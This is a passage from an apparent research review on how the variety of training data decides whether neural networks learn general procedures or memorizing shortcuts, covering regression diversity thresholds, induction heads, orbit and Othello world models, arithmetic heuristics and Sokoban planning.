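Gradient descent comes close to the search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer, because it repeatedly improves a candidate weight vector. Newton's iteration improves an estimate of an inverse matrix and never checks a candidate weight vector against the outputs. Hagiwara's network computes a few averages and divides, without using any candidates. All three methods still end at or near the weights with the smallest squared error.

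A looser definition could count any system whose answers reliably minimize something, but it would also include a calculator that finds the lowest point of $ax^2 + bx + c$ (for positive $a$) by computing $-b/2a$. The stricter definition seems more useful, but under it the regression networks don't clearly support the argument that variation selects for search. They do establish the weaker claim that varied instances can lead training to a procedure that works out each answer from the input.

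Linear regression may be an unusually bad test of whether a network has learned gradient descent, because it has a direct formula that a small network can use. Lasso, logistic regression and choosing a move in chess have no such formula. A network that does well at these must have learned either a procedure that improves its answer in steps or shortcuts that work well enough.

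## How many different problems it takes to produce a general solution

Most of the networks described so far received a new hidden vector with almost every training problem, so storing the vectors would have been useless. If training contains only a limited number of different problems, a network can also succeed with a *memorizing solution*, which identifies the training case and recalls a stored answer. A *general solution* computes the answer from the current input, so it also handles cases absent from training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of regression vectors, up to about a million, to find out when they learn each kind of solution.

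### Separating the amount of data from its variety

The basic experiment used $M$ vectors of eight weights each, drawn from a normal distribution and kept for the whole of training. Each training sequence used one of these vectors and 16 new points, with fresh random noise of variance 0.25 added to the outputs. The network therefore never received the same sequence twice, however small $M$ was. A normal run had 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, which gives about two million sequences per vector with 64 vectors and about 120 with a million.

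The amount of data and the variety of solutions it requires usually grow together, but this design separates them. $M$ corresponds to $N$ in the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, since it is the number of instances that need a different answer. The researchers could change $M$ while keeping the job, the network and the length of training the same.

They could also calculate the best possible predictions for two situations. If the hidden vector is certainly one of the training vectors $w_1, \ldots, w_M$, the best estimate is an average of all of them, weighted by how well each one fits the examples:

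$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

If the hidden vector can be any vector from the normal distribution, ridge regression gives the best estimate when its penalty strength $\lambda$ is set to the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

Suppose there is only one unknown weight, and the training vectors were +1 and −1. A new problem has a hidden weight of 0.5, and its examples are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The squared errors of +1 add up to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and those of −1 to 2.25 + 9 = 11.25. With a noise variance of 0.25, the memorizing solution weights +1 by $e^{-2.5}$ and −1 by $e^{-22.5}$, which is about 500 million times smaller. Its estimate is therefore almost exactly 1, and it predicts 3.0 at 3, where the right answer is 1.5. The ridge estimate is $\sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2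 + \sigma^2)$, or 2.5 / 5.25 ≈ 0.476, which predicts about 1.43. Further examples from the same line wouldn't help the memorizing solution, because they would only increase the weight of +1 relative to −1.

On a training problem, the memorizing solution does better than ridge regression. If the hidden weight is 1 and noise has lowered the first output from 1 to 0.5, the only example so far is (1, 0.5). For an input of 3, the right answer is 3, the memorizing solution predicts 2.89, and ridge regression predicts 1.2. Training consists entirely of such problems, so for any finite $M$ the memorizing solution has the lowest possible training loss, and a network that learns ridge regression instead has a higher one.

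In the toy model, training produces search when search performs better in training. That doesn't cover this case, where training can produce the general solution only if something keeps the network from reaching the memorizing one.

A general solution isn't necessarily closer to an optimizer, either. The memorizing formula scores $M$ candidates by their squared error and favours the best, which is close to a standard search. Ridge regression, the general solution, can be computed directly from a formula.

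### The diversity threshold

With up to about 64 vectors, the network performed like the memorizing solution. It did as well as possible on new data from the training vectors but poorly on new vectors. With more vectors, it moved gradually toward ridge regression and did much better on new vectors than the memorizing solution.

Raventós and colleagues found a sharper change when they doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping the vectors the same. With up to $2^{14}$ vectors (16,384), the extra data strengthened memorization. From $2^{15}$ vectors (32,768), it made the network's predictions more similar to those of ridge regression, even on the training vectors, where this increases the loss. The *diversity threshold* for this network therefore lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ vectors. Doubling the number of training steps had nearly the same effect as doubling the number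 of sequences in each step, and gave the same threshold.

The 32,768 vectors don't cover the space densely enough for memorizing them to solve the general problem, since the memorizing formula still did much worse than ridge regression on new vectors. The network also outperformed a blurred version of the formula, in which each stored vector stands for a cloud of similar ones, with the cloud size that worked best on new vectors. On vectors halfway between two training vectors, a network trained on 32 vectors did no better than the memorizing formula, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

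The threshold depends on the network and on the number of unknown weights:

| Network | Unknown weights | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, vectors of 64 numbers | 8 | 2,900 |
| 8 layers, vectors of 128 numbers | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| 12 layers, vectors of 256 numbers | 8 | 16,000 |
| 12 layers, vectors of 256 numbers | 16 | 33,000 |
| 12 layers, vectors of 256 numbers | 32 | 66,000 |

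In the 12-layer network, the threshold is about 2,000 vectors per unknown weight in all three cases, so it grows much more slowly than the space of possible vectors. By the earlier bound for stored lists, covering the space for 32 weights as finely as for eight would require raising the number of entries to the fourth power. With about a million training vectors, the network stayed close to ridge regression for every number of weights, while the memorizing formula moved further from it as the number of weights increased.

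Making the 4-layer network deeper or wider raised its threshold, as one would expect if larger networks can memorize more. Widening the 8-layer network made no difference. *Weight decay*, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every step, lowered the threshold, but the networks also performed worse overall.

### General solutions that fade

The order in which solutions appear during training helps explain the threshold. When the 4-layer network was trained on fewer vectors than the threshold, its predictions first moved closer to ridge regression and then away from it, toward the memorizing solution. The number of training steps before this turning point grew in proportion to about $M^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of vectors, $M$, delayed it by nearly 40%. Above the threshold, the network kept approaching ridge regression throughout training, even when Raventós and colleagues extended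 training to two million steps, or about a billion sequences.

This fading also occurs outside regression. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can emerge during training and later vanish, according to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026). Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) write in *Softmax ≥ Linear* that a network that can solve a task either from its context or by memorizing the answers usually uses the context first, then gradually switches to memorization. When they trained a network to sort points into five classes, its accuracy on contexts with randomly generated classes was high at first and then slowly declined. Their other experiments used about 410 million different sets of classes in training, too many for the network to store.

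*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that greater task diversity consistently moves transformers from memorizing to general solutions in regression, classification, and a problem where the network infers an urn's contents from the balls drawn so far. General solutions also faded at moderate diversity in these settings.

Fading means that a test result can go out of date as training continues. A network may solve new problems halfway through training and fail at them later, even though its training loss has improved the whole time. A single number also can't describe the effect of diversity, because networks trained on the same vectors can have different solutions depending on when training stops. This may be why Garg and colleagues' network did so well on new problems after training on only 10,000 vectors of 20 weights, fewer than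 the thresholds in the table suggest it needed.

### A race between circuits and a limit on storage

Gibson and colleagues looked inside networks to find out what happens at these transitions. Their random processes were *Markov chains* over ten symbols, each defined by a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and the transformer had two layers. The network went through up to four phases, which differ in whether it memorizes and in which statistics it uses:

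| | Counts of single symbols | Counts of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General | Predicts the symbols that are common in the sequence | Predicts the symbols that have usually followed the current one |
| Memorizing | Recognizes the chain by its common symbols and recalls its table | Recognizes the chain by its common pairs and recalls its table |

Almost every network began with the general solution based on single symbols. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then started to memorize, at first using single symbols and then gradually pairs. With more, it switched abruptly to the general solution based on pairs, which is the best possible for new chains.

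The two solutions based on pairs use different mechanisms. In the general solution, the first layer attaches to each symbol a copy of the previous one. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what came next. This mechanism, called an *induction head*, also occurs in large language models. In the memorizing solution, the network averages information about all neighbouring pairs into a single vector that identifies the chain, and its last part uses that vector to recall the right probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from a different chain, the network's predictions followed that chain instead.

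The threshold at 94 chains results from competition between a circuit that memorizes the chains and an induction head. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. Training gives more influence to whichever circuit currently predicts better, and the other then receives smaller updates. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit the model ends up using, even if the other would eventually have been more accurate.

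Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers slowed learning in the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Chance also matters near the threshold. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random starting weights. Some soon formed an induction head, while others still had none after 50,000 steps.

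With somewhat more than 94 chains, the network first learns the general solution, an induction head, but later switches to memorization because that gives a lower training loss. The time before the switch grows rapidly with the number of chains, and the measurements suggest that it becomes infinite at about 7,000. Close to that number, halving the remaining gap roughly quadruples the time. The share of chains that the network memorizes suggests a similar limit of about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, because the training loss was still falling slowly in the runs with the most chains, and no experiment can show that a network would never memorize.

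Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper threshold to limited storage. They built a simplified model of the memorizing circuit and varied its parts. Up to a point, the number of chains at which memorization stopped being advantageous grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain. This number fell tenfold when they removed one layer from the part that recalls the probabilities, but it hardly depended on the part that recognizes the chain, so telling thousands of chains apart is apparently much easier than storing the probabilities for each one.

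With a large enough vector and enough chains, the reduced model also learned a general solution, although it couldn't form an induction head.

The regression threshold looks more like the upper one. The general solution appears below it but then fades, while above it the solution has lasted through the longest training runs so far. A storage limit would also explain why enlarging the 4-layer network raised its threshold, though not why widening the 8-layer network had no effect.

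### Is the general solution just unfinished memorization?

Turnbull and Simon found the same rise and fall in *kernel regression*, a much older method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity. It has no layers in which circuits could form or compete. They treated a whole set of example points as one long input and wrote the memorizing solution as a sum of polynomial terms in that input's numbers. A kernel method learns the simple terms from little data but needs far more data to learn the complicated ones.

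The model first learns the average of the training vectors. Next it learns terms of degree three, which multiply three numbers from the input and nearly give the general solution. (The prediction after one gradient step from zero also consists of such terms.) Finally, it learns terms of higher degree, which pull its estimates toward the nearest training vector. With only 16 training vectors of five weights each, its error on new vectors came close to that of the general solution before rising again. The theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 training samples. Its predictions extend to $10^{12}$.

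On this account, a general solution is what a network has before it finishes memorizing, and the number of vectors matters only indirectly. The simple terms depend on the mean and variance of the training vectors, and the complicated ones depend on finer statistics. The vectors +1 and −1 in the earlier example have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as the normal distribution behind ridge regression. They differ from it only in finer statistics, such as the average fourth power, which is 1 rather than 3. A learner that has learned only the mean and variance can't distinguish the two. A larger random sample of vectors resembles the normal distribution more closely, so the learner needs more data to detect the difference.

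Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by removing higher-order statistics from the training vectors without changing the number of vectors. This substantially delayed memorization. They conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training vectors follow a normal distribution, not on how many there are. The experiment shows that the number of vectors isn't the only factor, but the conclusion is specific to this kind of regression, in which the general solution depends only on the mean and variance.

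Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much data each solution needs in a simple model of text. Every document draws its words at random from one of $M$ topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for $V$ words. The best general prediction for the next word depends only on the document so far:

$$\text{probability of a word} = \frac{\text{times it has occurred} + 1}{\text{words so far} + V}$$

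With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that makes up four of the first eight has a probability of 5/40, or 12.5%, of coming next. The formula doesn't contain $M$, and the data needed to learn it doesn't depend on $M$ either. The memorizing solution requires the probabilities of every topic, about $MV$ numbers. After training on $N$ documents of $T$ words, the best possible learner's loss exceeds that of the memorizing solution by about

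$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2NT}$$

Memorizing twice as many topics therefore takes twice as much text. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, the excess is about $62/N$, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 6,200 documents. One-layer transformers followed these predictions closely, although the theory has no adjustable constants.

Wurgaft and colleagues explained the same transition by assuming that networks favour solutions with short programs. Cagnetta and Christensen derive its timing from the data alone. In their theory, the general solution prevails for longer as the number of topics grows, but however many topics there are, this period ends if the network is flexible enough and gets enough data.

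### Covering the right directions

In other experiments, even an unlimited number of different vectors isn't enough. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, drew training vectors from *subspaces*, which restrict them to certain directions. For example, a network might train on some vectors in which only the first weight is nonzero and others in which only the second is. It could receive infinitely many of each kind, but none would have two nonzero weights. They define diversity by how many directions the subspaces don't share, not by the number of vectors.

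They proved that the best single layer of linear attention, given enough examples, handles any combination of the training directions, including combinations that never occur in training. In the example, it could solve problems with both weights nonzero. If the test vectors are tilted out of the training directions by an angle $\theta$, the error is

$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where $q$ is the number of training directions. At an angle of 30 degrees, the network misses a quarter of what it should predict, however many examples it receives. A six-layer standard transformer behaved in the same way. A network can therefore have a general solution for one range of problems and fail just outside it, which the count of training vectors wouldn't reveal.

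Diversity can also shorten the long wait before a network suddenly improves. According to Kwon and colleagues, a single layer first learns the directions that the subspaces share and then quickly learns the rest. In their approximate analysis, sharing some directions shortens the main part of the wait by up to 17% compared with training on all the directions at once, while sharing none doesn't shorten it.

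### How the network affects the result

Much of the theory uses linear attention because its training is easier to solve exactly. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) measure diversity as the number of training vectors divided by the number of unknown weights. This measure fits the roughly constant ratio that Raventós and colleagues observed. Lu, Letey and colleagues also found that a linear transformer and the memorizing formula both get better at new problems as this ratio increases, but at very different rates. But Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention can't represent the memorizing solution at all, so it can't show that solution replacing a general one.

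Such a layer can still overfit. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solved its training exactly. Its error on new problems eventually rises during training if there are few training problems, but falls steadily if there are many. Problems with more unknown weights need more variety. When each problem has $d$ unknown weights, the layer has about $d^2$ adjustable weights that matter, and fewer training problems than that leave some combinations of those weights undetermined. But every training example in their model has its own vector of unknown weights, so the amount of data and its variety always increase together, and the result can't show which of them helps.

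Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compared two small networks trained to predict a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of 32 numbers. Training used only 24 different weight vectors. One network applied a fixed transformation to the inputs before its attention layer, and the other learned a transformation after it. With 1.2 million training sequences, the first had slightly lower error on the training vectors, 0.037 compared with 0.046. On new vectors its error was 0.66, while the other's was 0.35, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. The first network had about 300,000 weights in its attention layer, and the other had about 1,000. Training on the same 24 vectors thus led to quite different amounts of generalization because the networks were designed differently.

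In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had already studied the effect of variety in classification rather than regression. They wanted a network that could learn new classification problems from examples, even problems from datasets very different from those it had trained on. Depending on its size and the number of training problems, a network memorized, identified which training problem it was facing, or learned from the examples in a general way.

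### What remains unexplained about the threshold

No theory yet predicts a standard transformer's threshold from its size and training data. The ratio of about 2,000 vectors per unknown weight is an observation that nobody has explained. The effect of network size is just as unclear, since increasing the width raised the threshold of the 4-layer network but not the 8-layer one.

Researchers also disagree about whether the threshold is permanent. If it reflects a limit on storage, a network trained on more tasks than the threshold will keep its general solution however long it trains. If the network generalizes only because it hasn't finished memorizing, more data should eventually raise the threshold. Raventós and colleagues gave the 4-layer network four times as much data and found the same threshold. In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, four times as much text is enough to memorize four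 times as many topics, so if regression followed a similar law, the threshold should have visibly risen. The unchanged threshold therefore favours a storage limit. However, Raventós and colleagues reduced the step size toward zero over each run, which may have stopped the network before it could memorize, and a billion sequences is far short of the $10^{12}$ samples to which Turnbull and Simon's predictions extend.

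The experiments with regression vectors are also hard to apply to other tasks, because they depend on knowing exactly what counts as one problem. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and measure its diversity. The number of documents can be a poor measure, because a million documents may contain only a few thousand different problems, or cover only a few of the ways problems can differ.

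## When varied instances yield a general procedure and when they yield shortcuts

In the regression experiments, every new problem needed its own answer. In many other tasks, a network could either learn one fixed rule for all the instances or work out each answer from examples in its input. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built such a task from pictures of handwritten characters. They separately varied the number of characters and the variety of drawings, and measured which method the network learned.

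### More characters and more drawings

The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight pictures, each followed by its label, and then a query picture whose label the transformer had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. In most experiments, 90% of sequences showed the query's character three times among the eight pictures, so the network could also find a matching picture and copy its label. A second character appeared three times as well, so picking the most common label wasn't enough.

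Both methods give the same answer in training, so Chan and colleagues tested them separately afterwards. To test in-context learning, they used two characters that were not in the training data, with four drawings of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in every sequence. Guessing between the two would be right half the time. To test the use of stored labels, they used characters from training with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the examples.

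As the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, the network became better at using the context and worse at recalling labels. Even after the same number of appearances per character, the network with 1,600 characters lagged far behind in learning the labels, so the result can't be explained by each character appearing less often. Rotating and flipping the pictures gave 12,800 characters and strengthened in-context learning further, but it also gave some pictures more than one label, because some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection. Multiple labels have their own effect, since in-context learning also increased when the researchers deliberately gave characters several possible labels and used only one within any sequence.

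They first used a single picture per character, so every appearance was identical, then added random noise to the pixels, and finally used all 20 drawings of each character. To their surprise, in-context learning grew stronger as the pictures became more varied, even though varied pictures are harder to recognize. Their explanation is that the variation hampered storing labels more than using the context. This makes sense because recalling a label requires recognizing a character in any handwriting among all the others, while using the context only requires finding the most similar of eight pictures.

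The 20 drawings of a character all have the same label, so adding drawings doesn't increase the number of solutions the job requires. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, $N$ would stay the same. The added drawings only change how hard the fixed rule is to learn. Variation in the inputs alone can therefore lead a network to work out its answers from the context, if the context makes that easy. The procedure it learns here, finding a similar picture and copying its label, is far from being an optimizer.

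The context helps only if characters recur within a sequence, and in-context learning required both this clustering and a large number of characters. Text is also clustered, since a rare name that occurs once in a document often occurs again. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that with more clustering, networks tend to skip an early phase of memorizing. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates how often a word recurs in a passage from how reliably the same word follows it. It roughly estimates that induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence, need a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15.

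Chan and colleagues also tried two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. With 1,600 characters and 15 training settings for each design, none did better than chance at in-context learning. They were also no better than the transformer at recalling stored labels, so they hadn't specialized in recall instead. But earlier researchers had trained recurrent networks to learn from examples by assigning new labels in every sequence. These networks may therefore be able to represent the procedure, even though they didn't find it when stored labels were available.

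In the experiments so far, all characters were equally common, and no transformer kept both abilities. The researchers then made the frequency of the $x$-th most common character proportional to $1/x^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the first, roughly as with words in natural languages. Networks trained on this mixture recalled the labels of the ten most common characters and also used the context for new ones, but they never memorized the rare characters. A single network can evidently use a shortcut for common instances and a more general procedure for the rest.

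### Why stored answers can crowd out a procedure

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these results with a much simpler network, which had two attention layers and a small classifier. The pictures became lists of 63 numbers:

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon \eta}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$, $\eta$ is random noise, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much the members of a class differ. More classes, a larger $\varepsilon$ and more clustering all favoured in-context learning.

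Reddy suggests that the network learns the two methods independently, at different speeds, until one or both have brought the loss close to zero and almost no error is left to drive further learning. Clustering speeds up learning from the context, while more classes and more variation slow down the storing of labels. On this account, variation favours the general procedure by giving the network more time to learn it before stored labels bring the loss close to zero.

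The training score can override this effect. If some sequences lacked an example of the query's class, Reddy's network always ended up relying on stored labels, because copying from the context couldn't solve those sequences. Reddy then mixed in sequences of new classes with random labels, which stored labels can't solve. Neither method alone could now solve every sequence, so the network learned both.

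*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly memorized answers hinder a transformer from learning to look answers up in its context. The two-layer transformer had to complete a pair of words that had usually appeared earlier in the sequence. A common word has a usual partner that the network can memorize, such as "Turing" after "Alan", but in some sequences the partner is different, as in a document about the mathematician Alan Baker. Each rare word occurs in only one sequence, so memorizing its partner is useless.

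Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that are rare words, and $f_v$ the share of common words with an unusual partner. The network learned the usual partners first. From then on, the average update that builds the induction head shrinks to about this fraction of its former size:

$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

If a tenth of the queries are rare words and a tenth of the common ones have an unusual partner, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Training then builds the induction head with less than a fifth of the signal it would otherwise have. If there are no rare words or unusual partners, the fraction is zero. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in the context among many irrelevant pairs, the updates are about $b$ times as large.

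The formula is the share of instances that stored answers get wrong. It doesn't include the number of different pairs, so a million pairs would hold back the induction head as much as a hundred if the network could memorize them all. This is because an instance that the network already gets right barely changes its weights. The derivation assumes a large vocabulary, fully learned associations and a simplified transformer.

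A general procedure can also be hard to find if its parts are useless on their own, as the two layers of an induction head might seem to be. Gibson and colleagues found that when the data come from Markov chains, weak regularities give each part a small benefit of its own. With ten symbols, a random chain returns to the same symbol after two steps about 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 10% if all symbols were equally likely. Attending to the previous symbol, as the first layer does, therefore helps slightly from the start. When the researchers removed this regularity from the data, that attention developed more slowly. Hubinger and colleagues had worried that gradient descent couldn't reach a search procedure whose early stages don't help, and here the early stages helped only because of a minor feature of the data.

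### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Training on an enormous variety of instances can also produce a network that predicts almost perfectly but has apparently not learned the rule that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. The systems had one to ten planets, with varying masses and orbit shapes. The network had to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

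One law produced all of these orbits. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output forces. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in about 9,000 two-body systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. In five samples of 1,000 predictions, they found five different formulas. Three of these didn't include the distance at all, and one was

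$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

For comparison, a simple nearest-neighbour method was given the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. That conclusion may be too strong, because the samples were drawn at random from the same test set and all the predictions came from one trained network. The five formulas may be five bad descriptions of one irregular function. Either way, the network had no simple law of force that it could readily use for the new task.

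A broader test gave a similar result. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. After further training on one of them, the network often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

The network still has to get something general from its input, since it predicts orbits in solar systems it wasn't trained on. It could do this without computing forces. Johannes Kepler found before Newton that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, so a network could fit an ellipse to the positions so far and continue the curve.

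Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence of this in transformers they trained on simpler orbits. They blamed part of the earlier failure on Vafa and colleagues' encoding of positions, which put each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a probe could only roughly recover the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

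They then changed how many past positions the network could use. Newton's method needs only two. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is a planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $M$ the mass of the sun, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{GM}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\, \mathbf{r}_t$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. The table shows how much of the variation in each kind of quantity the probes could recover from the networks.

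| Positions available | Forces | Shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% | Higher |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% | Lower |

Given 100 positions, the network could have calculated forces from the last two alone, but it learned a different method. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise, so it predicts better. They expect the force-based method to carry over better to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. The evidence comes entirely from probes, so the networks may not use the quantities the probes detect. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received directly.

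Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network to predict moves from 20 million games, and the networks' top choices were almost always legal. When the researchers trained one of the networks further to output the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. In other tests, all the networks were more likely to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Telling those boards apart wouldn't have helped the networks predict legal moves.

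### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Addition has a short general method that children learn at school, and ordinary text contains many different sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested whether four language models had learned such a method. The models had to answer problems like "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. For Llama3-8B, the model the researchers studied most closely, all the numbers were between 0 and 1,000.

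They replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from other problems, to find the parts that affect the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. (A neuron here is one unit of the small conventional network inside a layer.)

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these important neurons to simple patterns in the problem. One neuron became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number.

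Many weak rules can together give an exact answer. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one rule supports the numbers from 150 to 180, another supports numbers ending in 8, and a third supports numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all three, though none of the rules is a stored answer or a method of subtraction.

To check that the model used the rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes with no neurons switched off, it usually had rules for the problem, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

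In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the rules developed gradually and already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest version that could do it well. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method or were being replaced by one, so the rules weren't left over from an early phase of training either.

These results concern answers a model gives in one step. Current models often write out their reasoning first, which lets them use the school method one digit at a time. The four models also received a number like 226 as a single symbol, which hides the digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models given each digit separately might work differently. They also point to small networks that have learned genuine algorithms for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a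 clock.

### When shortcuts win

Musat and colleagues derived their formula for one kind of network, but the same reasoning helps explain the other cases. Once a network has learned a shortcut, training can build a general procedure only from the errors that remain. If every regression problem has a new hidden vector, a network that relies on stored vectors makes large errors on almost all of them. In Othello, confusing two boards with the same legal moves causes no error in predicting those moves.

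Orbits are like Othello in this respect. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on each other, so every training orbit was an ellipse, and a network that continued the ellipses could not reduce its error by learning about forces. They also trained a network on systems of two bodies with similar masses, and again failed to recover Newton's law. But two such bodies also move in ellipses around their common centre of mass, so the shortcut of continuing the ellipse worked just as well. Three bodies of similar mass usually follow much less regular paths. Training on those would be a better test, because fitting ellipses would fail and calculating forces would reduce the error. Training on ten million solar systems may therefore do less to teach a network the law of gravity than training on fewer systems chosen so that the shortcut fails.

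The number of errors a shortcut leaves also depends on how much the network can store, so the number of instances still matters, as it did for the diversity threshold in regression. It matters less when instances have a lot in common, because one partial rule helps with many of them. There are about 500,000 additions with a result of at most 1,000, and a few thousand neurons cover most of them well enough. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible problems by about a hundred but adds only one step to the school method. Longer numbers should therefore favour the school method, provided the network can carry it out.

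Whether varied instances yield a general procedure or shortcuts depends partly on the architecture, since a transformer's fixed number of layers limits the steps it can take before answering. The form of the input also matters, for example when numbers are encoded in a way that hides their digits. When the architecture rules out a general procedure or makes it very hard to learn, more varied training may just produce more shortcuts.

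The result of training on games like chess and Sokoban is harder to predict from these considerations. Good habits are enough to solve many positions, but looking ahead solves some that habits get wrong, so training could produce either method or a mixture.

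## Networks trained on one game that learn to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. Solving levels is one task, but each level has its own layout of walls, boxes and targets and needs different moves. Some habits, such as keeping boxes out of corners, carry over between levels. A network could rely on a large stock of these habits, or it could work out a route for each level.

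Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid. They used *model-free* reinforcement learning, which gives the network no simulator for trying out moves and no search program. After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99% of new levels. The best conventional network they tried had more than 25 times as many weights and failed four times as often. A system that learned a simulator of the game and tried out moves in it solved 84%.

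Their network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move. It also keeps the numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation.

### Fewer levels and more time

Guez and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller version, with one layer that ran once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network generalized better, perhaps because the extra passes gave it enough steps to work out a route. In the regression experiments, by contrast, enlarging the 4-layer network made memorizing easier.

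The networks with 1,000 levels did worse even on their training levels, although a thousand solutions should be easier to memorize than 900,000. Guez and colleagues think the problem was exploration. A network that learns from rewards has to solve a level by chance before it can learn the solution, and a large collection contains easier levels that prepare it for harder ones. The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues leaves out this benefit of variety.

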